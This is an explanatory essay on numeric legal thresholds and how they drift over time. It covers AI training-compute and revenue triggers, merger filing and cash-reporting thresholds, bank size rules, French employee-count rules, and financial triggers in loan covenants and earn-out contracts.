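# Revenue and Computing Power as Legal Thresholds, and Whether They Stay Stable

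## How a number becomes a legal trigger

Many laws and contracts attach a duty, a right or a payment to a number. Two recent examples come from AI regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a developer of the most advanced AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if the developer and its affiliates have combined annual gross revenue of more than $500 million (archived copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) arithmetic operations (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, wording as of July 2026).

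A threshold, or trigger, is a stated level of a quantity at which a legal duty, right or payment begins or ends. The target is what the rule-maker cares about, which is rarely the quantity in the text. California's legislators wanted the revenue threshold to identify "well-resourced" developers, and the EU's wanted to identify models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Revenue and computing power are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that the law uses in place of the target. Computing power is two steps away from the target. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the amount of computing stands in for what a model can do, which in turn stands in for the risk.

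Because training compute is only a proxy for danger, a legal threshold based on it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Suppose a law imposes duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that only translates between languages, though the duties would protect nobody. It would exempt a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, nearly all of them on genetic data, that can design a virus. Lawyers call the law overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the virus designer, but also every harmless model between 10^24 and 10^25. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, dealt with this by adding a second threshold. Its general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models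 trained primarily on biological sequence data it was 10^23.

Lawmakers accept such errors because the target is hard to observe. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the computing proxy because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. They concede that the proxy is crude and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model passed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A fair number of false alarms is tolerable under this scheme, since each leads only to a notification and some testing. Missed models are harder to excuse, because nobody checks the ones that fall below the threshold.

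### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centers, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand chips a year. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the actual number needed is higher.

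Developers rarely count the steps one by one. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and its logic is short. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. The training text comes in tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then runs a second pass backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much work, or four operations per parameter. That makes six for every parameter and every token:

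C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its parameter count, training tokens and training compute. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 is about 3.79 × 10^25 operations, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the European threshold, but well below the 10^26 operations that a model must exceed before SB 53 applies to its developer, whatever the developer's revenue.

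The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation that grows with the length of text a model handles at once, which is small as long as the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) is well above a twelfth of that length. The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula for large models of the standard type in the annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. But its footnote compares a twelfth of the text length with the total number of parameters instead of the width, a condition that practically any language model meets. The annex also allows a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one worked example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50 percent use, that gives about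 10^23 operations.

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters idle on each token, and the convention, which *UberWeb* (2026) follows, is to put only the active parameters into the formula. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active on any given token, and its developer trains it on as much text as Llama. Training takes 3.7 × 10^24 operations by the active count and 3.7 × 10^25 by the total count, and only the second figure is above the European threshold. The active count is the right one, since idle parameters do no arithmetic, but a law that just said "parameters" would leave the choice open to dispute. Smaller differences in the formula also affect results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three formulas that differ in whether they include the model's vocabulary tables and the work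 of relating tokens to one another. Applied to the same training runs, they gave noticeably different estimates of how fast models improve with compute.

A larger dispute is whether to count the computing done after the main training run, when developers fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples or rewarding good answers. California and the EU count it, but Heim and Koessler advised against doing so. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also often fine-tune the same model again later. They also report that improvements after the main run can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. If both findings are right, neither way of counting captures these gains, because they are far out of proportion to the compute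 used.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of measurement exists. They argue that small discrepancies matter little because training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. That is a fair point about the trend, but it is little help to a developer close to a threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer that estimates 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25.

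### Rules and standards

A law that simply covered "dangerous AI models" would avoid these counting problems but create others, a tradeoff legal theorists have long studied. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is a rule, whose content the legislature sets before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, whose content a court supplies afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out beforehand where the line should go. Standards tend to cost more each time somebody applies them, whether that is a person deciding how to act or a judge reviewing the act later.

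Suppose a rule costs $1 million to work out and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to draft and $10,000 to apply. The total costs are equal after 100 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Kaplow's second point is that when people can cheaply find out what a rule means for something they are about to do, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

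The first argument doesn't fit laws about the largest AI models well. These laws deliberately cover few companies, so the effort of setting a number is spread over few cases. The second argument fits better. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million when the paper was written, and a company about to spend that much will want to know whether legal duties follow. Similarly, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it proposes changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

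A statute can combine a rule with a standard. Article 51 of the AI Act begins with a standard, "high impact capabilities", which somebody has to evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and then adds the figure of 10^25 as a shortcut. Kaplow separated the question of whether a law is a rule or a standard from the question of how detailed it is, and the AI Act shows why. One of its annexes lists seven criteria for judging a model, including its size, training data and number of users. The list is much more detailed than a single number, but it works as a standard because a developer cannot know how the Commission will weigh the criteria until it decides.

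### Four causes of drift

A threshold drifts when whom or what it covers changes but its wording does not. Correcting drift takes another round of research, so the legislature pays for the rule again. On the invented figures above, a rewrite at the full $1 million needs about 111 further cases to recover its cost. Drift can come from prices, the link between proxy and target, the method of counting, or the people the threshold affects.

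Inflation is the most obvious reason a fixed dollar threshold changes in effect. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil suits over more than twenty dollars (Constitution Annotated, 2022). Twenty dollars in 1800 was worth about as much as $359 in 2023, so the amendment now covers much smaller disputes. Inflation would also lower the $500 million threshold in SB 53 in real terms. At 3 percent a year, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after a decade, and the law would cover smaller firms.

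The link between a proxy and its target can weaken even when the proxy is measured correctly. In the early twentieth century, several European countries taxed cars on a horsepower figure calculated from cylinder dimensions. The figure was close to real engine power at first, but as engines improved, real power exceeded it, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Training compute can become a worse proxy for capability in the same way, because of gains in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields. As efficiency rises, a new model below the threshold can match an old one above it. This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will reach companies with less money to spend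 on compliance.

A change in the counting method can move an unchanged model across a legal threshold. The European Commission's annex lists computing that developers may leave out of the count, such as testing a finished model, and states that the list may change as the technology evolves.

Companies may also arrange their affairs to stay just below a threshold, which is called avoidance. For example, a company with $495 million in revenue by November has a reason to delay a large invoice until January. SB 53 blocks one simple form of avoidance, splitting a company in two, by adding up the revenue of affiliates. Heim and Koessler think compute is harder to game than most measures, because a developer who uses less of it generally ends up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. This argument holds for a given training method, but it is weaker where a developer can make up the shortfall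 with work that the rules don't count.

### Repairs, and who may make them

Drafters have five main tools against drift:

- Indexation adjusts the figure automatically by a published index, such as consumer prices or national output.
- Amendment by an agency lets officials reset the figure without a new statute, as Article 51 requires the European Commission to do when technical progress makes it necessary.
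- An expiry date ends the figure on a fixed day unless someone renews or replaces it.
- A combined test joins two measures, so that one can make up for the failings of the other.
- A rebuttable presumption draws a legal conclusion from the measured fact but allows the affected party to prove that the conclusion is wrong in its case.

Indexation corrects only for price changes, not for the other three causes, since no statistical office publishes an index of algorithmic efficiency. A presumption that only the regulated company can challenge helps when the threshold covers companies it shouldn't, but not when it misses companies it should cover, because a company below the threshold has no reason to complain.

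When a law combines two tests, its scope depends heavily on whether it joins them with "or" or "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, used first one and then the other. The May 2024 text covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance test widened the bill to include models that matched that performance with fewer operations as efficiency improved. The final text covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. At first the cost condition would have excluded nothing, because that much computing already cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, more models would have fallen below the cost threshold and outside the bill.

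The final bill also called for a state agency to replace the compute figure with its own from January 2027, but the old figure would have stayed in place if the agency failed to act. The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, which only a new statute could alter.

That split reflects a choice about whether the legislature or an agency should write the definition. A legislature enacts a statutory definition, while an agency issues a regulatory one, normally under a power that a statute gives it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies usually have more technical expertise and can revise their rules more easily, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is open to fewer kinds of legal challenge. Many schemes use both, with a general definition from the legislature and a detailed one from the agency. Executive Order 14110 followed this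 pattern, though it was not a statute. It described dangerous models in words, told the Department of Commerce to set and update the technical conditions, and used 10^26 operations as an interim threshold. SB 53 gives the agency less power, since the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Even for a US agency, making a rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds some months. The agency generally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, answer them, and then wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. It can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did with the waiting period for a rule on AI chips in October 2023.

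The agency may also have to defend its number in court, which has become harder in the United States. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough to uphold the rule under the doctrine of the time, *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court would now decide for itself which definition fits the statute better, unless Congress had clearly given that decision to the agency.

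Congress can avoid the problem by granting the power expressly, but it then has to guess what the agency will need. An agency with authority to set "the quantity of computing power" could change the figure as often as it liked. But if compute stopped being a good guide to what models can do, the agency might not be able to use a different measure under that wording.

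## Dollar and size thresholds in merger, banking and labour law

Congress can also tie a threshold to a published index rather than leaving updates to an agency's discretion, as it did for merger filings. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The requirement is meant to catch mergers that would reduce competition, and the main proxy for that is the size of the transaction. The original threshold of $15 million lasted over two decades. Amendments passed in 2000 raised it to $50 million from February 2001 and required the FTC to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with changes in gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce.

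### Merger filings and national output

The formula in the U.S. Code compares the latest fiscal year with the year that ended on September 30, 2003:

threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the base year)

The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) adjusts an original $1 billion to $2.678 billion for 2026, a ratio of 2.678. Multiplying $50 million by the same ratio gives $133.9 million, the threshold since February 17, 2026. That is up from $126.4 million the year before, according to Foley's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). The threshold fell slightly after the recessions of 2008–2009 and 2020, to $63.4 million in 2010 and $92 million in 2021.

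The same ratio is used to adjust the other figures in the test. Companies must file for any deal worth more than $535.5 million (originally $200 million), whatever their own size. For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, they must file only if they meet a size test, which generally requires one company to have at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million.

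GNP grows with population and productivity as well as prices, so this threshold has risen faster than inflation. The FTC's notice shows the gap in the filing-fee schedule, where Congress tied the deal sizes that determine the fee to GNP and the fees themselves to consumer prices. From fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025, the deal sizes rose by 17.4 percent and the largest fee rose by 9.3 percent. If Congress had tied the filing threshold to consumer prices from the start, the threshold would now be about $87 million, and a $100 million merger, which does not require notification today, would require it.

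Indexing a merger threshold to GNP keeps it at a constant share of the economy. This makes sense if the aim is to catch deals of national importance. It makes less sense if the aim is to protect competition between the only two clinics in a town, whose market may not grow when national output does.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Thomas Wollmann tested how a higher threshold affects competition. The 2001 increase immediately exempted a large group of mergers from notification. The agencies' annual reports count 4,926 reported deals in fiscal 2000 and 1,187 in fiscal 2002, but the end of the dot-com boom also reduced the number of mergers. Wollmann therefore compared newly exempt deals, those below $50 million, with larger ones. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors with mergers between companies in different industries, because a general rise in the popularity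 of small deals should have increased both kinds.

He found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply relative to the others. The exemption removed only the duty to notify, so the agencies could still sue to block a small merger, but they seldom learned of one in time. The study doesn't show that every additional merger was harmful, since two firms can share an industry code without competing for the same customers. Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), comes closer to showing harm. Of the acquisitions that would have left patients with very little local choice, the FTC blocked nearly all those that companies had to report and very few of the exempt ones.

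The 2001 increase was largely a correction for inflation. Fifteen million dollars in 1976 had the buying power of about $45 million in 2000, so the new threshold was close to the old one in real terms. The increase still let through mergers that the agencies would have investigated the year before, so some of the coverage that inflation had added over two decades was useful. Indexing a threshold to inflation keeps its real value constant even if the original amount was poorly chosen.

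### The $10,000 cash report

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required reports that would be highly useful to investigators and left the details to the Treasury. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, and it has not changed since.

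The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had followed consumer prices. With inflation of around 3 percent a year since then, it would be close to $80,000 in 2026. The threshold now covers transactions that would have been worth about $1,250 when the Treasury wrote the rule. The adjusted figure also depends on the starting date. The Digital Chamber, a trade group that wants a higher threshold, counts from 1970 in *TDC Applauds the Introduction of H.R. 1799* and arrives at $86,000.

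Banks and other businesses filed 9 million of these reports in 1992, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993). They filed 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 and, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 21.5 million in fiscal 2025. Inflation explains only part of the growth. Casinos and money transmitters also have to file, and software is better than a bank teller at noticing that several small deposits add up to more than $10,000. Card payments have slowed the growth. Still, GAO estimates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of those filed in 2023.

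From 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed in those years. FinCEN's own estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, but some banks told GAO that the real figure was between $10 and $81. At the 2025 volume, these figures imply a total cost of between $73 million and $1.7 billion a year, a range too wide to settle whether the reports are worth the money.

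Investigators want to keep the threshold where it is. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies expected a higher threshold to hurt their ability to fight crime. The IRS (2026) defended the current figure by reporting that nearly half of the investigations its criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of all reports are below $20,000, so anyone who appears in several reports will probably appear in a small one. It also doesn't show that the report made a difference to the case. By FinCEN's figures, 11.7 percent of these investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing of any kind, and 9.2 percent of that group began with a cash report, or about 1 in 100 of all the investigations.

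A better argument for the low threshold is that attempts to avoid it attract attention, which many officials told GAO is part of what makes the cash report useful. Splitting a large deposit into several small ones to avoid a report, known as structuring, is itself a federal crime, and banks must report suspected cases. FinCEN received over 500,000 such reports in 2023 about transactions below the threshold. Avoidance usually weakens a threshold, but here it provides evidence. It also brings suspicion on innocent people, since some customers split a deposit only because they dislike giving a bank their personal details.

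The Treasury could have raised the figure at any time in the past 54 years without a new statute. In a law enacted at the start of 2021, Congress ordered it to review the threshold by January 2022, but it still hadn't reported by July 2024. FinCEN's 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programs left the threshold unchanged, which annoyed two chairmen at the House Financial Services Committee (2026). In July FinCEN's director said that senior Treasury officials might still act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Meanwhile, FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for cash transactions to $1,000 for some money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). An agency's power to amend a threshold is a weak protection against drift unless the agency is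 required to use it, as the FTC is required to make its yearly adjustment.

A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would remove the Treasury's choice too. It would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for consumer prices every five years, rounding to the nearest $500. Because $30,000 is well under half of the 1972 threshold adjusted for inflation, the bill would leave most of the erosion since 1972 in place but prevent more of it. The committee sent the bill to the full House in March 2026.

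### Bank size and the failures of 2023

Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank supervision by much more than indexing would have. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. Bank holding companies at or above it had to undergo stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession, and meet tighter rules on capital and ready cash. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Indexing it to consumer prices would have raised it to about $58 billion by then, and indexing it to national output would have raised it to about $68 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a different view of which banks could endanger the financial system.

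Supporters argued that a regional bank that takes deposits and makes loans has little in common with a Wall Street firm ten times its size, and that the rules cost it too much. Barney Frank, a sponsor and namesake of the 2010 act, had also come to think $50 billion was too low, though by then he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit. The old threshold had affected behavior. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets at around $49 billion for several years and grew past $50 billion once the law changed. Opponents replied that several mid-sized banks could get into trouble at the same time. The 2018 act partly addressed this concern by allowing the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion to relax many requirements for that group.

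Three banks in that range failed in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, Signature about $110 billion and First Republic about $229 billion. When the first two collapsed in March, federal officials invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. In doing so, they judged that banks well below $250 billion could threaten the financial system.

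It is harder to show that the old rules would have saved them. The Fed's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, is the best evidence that they would have helped. Under the requirements in force before 2019, the bank's easily sold assets would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023, so it would have had to correct the shortfall or face consequences. The review also concluded that the lighter approach had made supervisors less assertive. But it found that supervisors had already identified serious weaknesses and failed to make the bank fix them, a problem no asset threshold would have solved. The stress tests of those years mostly modeled recessions with falling interest rates, while the bank lost money because rates rose. The Fed's 2019 rule, more than the statute, set the requirements for a bank of this size.

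The way the Fed measured size caused another problem. It averaged a bank's assets over four quarters and then gave it time to adjust, so that a brief increase wouldn't trigger new duties. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size in 2020 and 2021, but its first stress test under the Fed's rules wasn't due until 2024. Total assets were also a poor measure of how fast customers might leave. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. A bank half as large with similar depositors could have failed just as quickly.

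Despite this experience, regulators, banks and lawmakers in 2026 are pushing for higher thresholds. The Fed plans to raise its thresholds so that banks can grow larger before stricter standards apply (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). It is also considering adjusting the fixed dollar amounts in its own rules every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Banks would prefer the triggers for harsher capital rules to follow economic growth (Bautzer, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, 2026). A bill that would tie certain banking thresholds to national output passed the House 270 to 155 in July, according to ICBA (2026), the community banks' trade association, and needs 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026).

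Indexing a threshold to national output assumes that a bank's danger depends on its size relative to the economy. The $250 billion threshold set in 2018, adjusted this way, would already be above $370 billion, and all three failed banks would be even further below it. Indexing would preserve the judgment Congress made in 2018 without testing it against the failures of 2023.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

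A threshold that counts employees needs no adjustment for inflation, so avoidance can be studied separately from inflation's effects. In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and, if it wants to dismiss ten or more people at once, negotiate a formal plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) measures how firms respond, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

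The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases. In France it jumped just below the 50-employee threshold and then dropped, with fewer than half as many firms at 50 employees as at 49. In a model used to estimate the cost of the extra duties that begin at 50, better managers run larger firms. A manager who would do best with 52 employees compares the profit lost by stopping at 49 with the cost of the duties, and often stops. One who would do best with 200 pays the cost but hires somewhat fewer people, because each is now more expensive. The first response creates the cluster at 49 and the gap above it. The second reduces the number of firms at every larger size, and the extent of that reduction helped show how costly the duties are.

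The estimated cost is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The estimated loss to the economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall to absorb that cost. It was 3.4 percent of national output in the main estimate and 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The cluster is visible in the data, but the loss is calculated from a model that leaves out any benefit workers get from a works council or a safety committee.

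Some of the cluster may also come from firms under-reporting their workforce. The French study relied mainly on employee numbers that firms reported in their tax filings. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared such numbers with payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* The cluster was much smaller in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms reporting 49 employees had more. If so, the rules distorted hiring less than the tax data suggested, and many workers were missing protections the law gave them. The remedy also depends on the cause, since auditing employee counts helps against false reports but does nothing about a firm that really has stopped hiring.

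A French law of 2019 tried to reduce the incentive for firms to stop growing just below a threshold. For many obligations, a firm now has to stay at or above the threshold for five consecutive years before the obligation applies. The law also made the method of counting employees more uniform. A growing firm can now hire its fiftieth employee without immediately taking on these obligations, but some firms of 60 or 70 people remain exempt for years. Silicon Valley Bank similarly outgrew its rules before stricter ones took effect.

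Indexation doesn't remove this incentive either. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart (2023) found about 40 percent more US mergers than expected just below the filing thresholds in force at the time. These deals more often had contract terms that let the parties assign a lower value to the transaction, and afterwards the buyers and their competitors tended to have higher profit margins and prices. The FTC changes the threshold every year, but it announces the new figure in advance, so dealmakers can plan around $133.9 million as easily as around $50 million. Chip designers similarly built products to fit just under US export limits. The merger rules allow the FTC to disregard a deal structure whose purpose is to avoid filing, but the agency first has to find out about the deal.

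## Revenue and earnings triggers in private contracts

Private contracts also attach consequences to financial figures. A lender can demand early repayment if a borrower's debt grows too large for its earnings, and the seller of a company may receive more if later revenue passes an agreed level. Unlike the FTC, which may never hear of a small merger, each party to a contract has money at stake and a reason to check the other's calculations. The parties can also agree in advance what to do if the figure stops working as intended because accounting rules change, one side controls it, or nobody publishes it any more.

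### When the accounting rules change

Large business loans usually contain financial covenants, promises to keep certain ratios within limits. A common covenant limits leverage, the ratio of a company's debt to its yearly earnings, usually measured as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Depreciation and amortization spread the cost of long-lived assets over their useful lives. The lender uses the leverage ratio as a proxy for the risk that the borrower won't repay. A breach typically lets the lender demand the whole loan back, though many lenders accept a fee or a higher interest rate instead.

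The ratio depends on accounting standards that neither party controls. US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and companies in many other countries follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Under the old versions of both, a company that rented a shop on an ordinary "operating" lease recorded the rent as an expense each year and could disclose the future payments only in the footnotes. Under two new standards, IFRS 16 and its American counterpart ASC 842, nearly all leases longer than 12 months now appear on the balance sheet as liabilities (Desmarais 2019, *New Accounting Standards Can Significantly Impact Credit Agreements*). IFRS 16 took effect in 2019. Private US companies had to adopt ASC 842 for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2021, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

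Suppose a borrower has debt of $300 million and EBITDA of $100 million, and its loan limits debt to 3.25 times EBITDA. The borrower also rents shops for $15 million a year. Under the new standard, IFRS 16, the remaining rent payments count as an $80 million liability, which raises debt to $380 million. The standard also replaces the rent expense with depreciation and interest, which EBITDA excludes, so EBITDA rises to $115 million. The ratio rises from 3.0 to about 3.3, which is above the limit.

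Old rules: 300 ÷ 100 = 3.0

New rules: (300 + 80) ÷ (100 + 15) = 380 ÷ 115 ≈ 3.3

The borrower is now in breach, though it has the same shops, pays the same rent and has the same cash in the bank.

The ratio of debt to earnings rises whenever the lease liability divided by the yearly rent is higher than the old ratio. Here, 80 ÷ 15 is 5.3, and the old ratio was 3.0. If the leases were close to expiry and the liability was only $30 million, the ratio would fall to about 2.9, and the borrower could take on $44 million of new debt instead of $25 million. Decreases are less common than increases, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Latest in European Leveraged Finance Mind the GAAP*, a law firm's guide for borrowers.

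Under ASC 842, the same company still counts rent on an operating lease as an operating cost, so its earnings stay at $100 million. If the loan counts the lease liability as debt, the ratio rises to 3.8. But the US standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), classes these liabilities as operating liabilities rather than debt, so under many contracts the ratio would stay at 3.0. The same business can therefore have a ratio of 3.0, 3.3 or 3.8, depending on the accounting standard and the loan's definition of debt. Other terms of the loan can also be affected. The law firm De Brauw (2020) warns that a limit on new borrowing may extend to operating leases, in which case renting another shop could put the company in breach.

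A "frozen GAAP" clause prevents this by keeping the old accounting rules for the covenant test. A common version appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Changes in GAAP Clause in Contracts*, a collection of wording from real agreements. It requires the parties to negotiate in good faith if a change in GAAP affects a ratio and the borrower or enough of the lenders ask for an amendment. The amendment must preserve the ratio's original purpose. Until the parties agree, they keep calculating the ratio under the old rules.

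That interim rule matters most if the talks fail, because the borrower in the example stays at 3.0 and the lenders gain nothing by stalling. CFO Dive also describes a "semi-frozen" clause, under which the parties only agree to renegotiate. Without an interim rule, the borrower would have to bargain while already in breach. Even the common version takes effect only if somebody asks. Other wording in the Law Insider collection, from credit agreements of Cisco Systems and Ibotta among others, requires no request for leases and keeps their old treatment until the parties agree otherwise.

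FASB knew that its new standard could cause breaches but thought the risk was small. According to Occupier, a company that sells lease-accounting software, the board noted that a significant portion of loans had frozen or semi-frozen clauses, and banks had told the board they were unlikely to end a good customer relationship over a breach caused only by an accounting change. The second reason is less reassuring for a struggling borrower, whose bank may want a reason to end the relationship.

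### When one side controls the figure

Freezing the rules is enough only if neither party can influence the number itself, and in an earn-out the buyer can. An earn-out is a part of a company's sale price that the buyer pays only if the company later reaches agreed results. It lets a seller who expects fast growth and a buyer who doubts it agree on a deal. But the buyer runs the company after the sale, so it decides how many salespeople to hire and when to launch products, and it owes less if the results are poor.

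The parties can reduce this problem by choosing a figure that is harder to manipulate. Sellers often prefer revenue to profit, because a buyer can lower profit by charging the company for shared offices or managers. Similar accounting choices could affect a $100 billion profit test, such as the one Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on. Revenue can also be ambiguous. AI companies, like others, have to choose whether to count it before or after a sales partner's share. Even a perfectly defined figure depends on how the buyer runs the business.

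The US defense contractor Qinetiq North America bought Cyveillance, a cybersecurity company, for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if revenue reached a certain level. Revenue fell short, and the sellers sued. Their contract barred Qinetiq from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting the Earn-Out Payment". The sellers argued that this covered anything Qinetiq knew would hurt their chances of receiving the earn-out. In *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. Qinetiq North America Operations LLC* (Strine, 2015), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reading and held that a wish to avoid the payment had to be at least part of the buyer's motive.

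Under this clause, a buyer that closes a sales office to save money owes nothing, even if it knows that revenue will then miss the earn-out level. If avoiding the earn-out was also one of its reasons, it has broken the contract. The clause therefore gives sellers little protection against an indifferent buyer. Even when a buyer did intend to avoid the earn-out, sellers rarely have emails that show this before they sue.

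The Cyveillance sellers also relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that Delaware courts read into every contract to fill gaps. But during negotiations the sellers had asked Qinetiq to promise enough capital and staff and to keep bidding for new contracts, and Qinetiq had refused. The court would not use the implied covenant to give them terms they had failed to negotiate.

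A steep payment formula makes the conflict worse. In 2021 the games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind Subnautica, for $500 million plus an earn-out of up to $250 million. According to *From Chatbot to Chancery*, by the law firm DarrowEverett, Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million. At that rate it would owe the full $250 million once revenue reached about $150 million. Between those two levels, each extra dollar of revenue cost Krafton more than it brought in, so Krafton stood to gain if the studio's next game came out after the measurement period.

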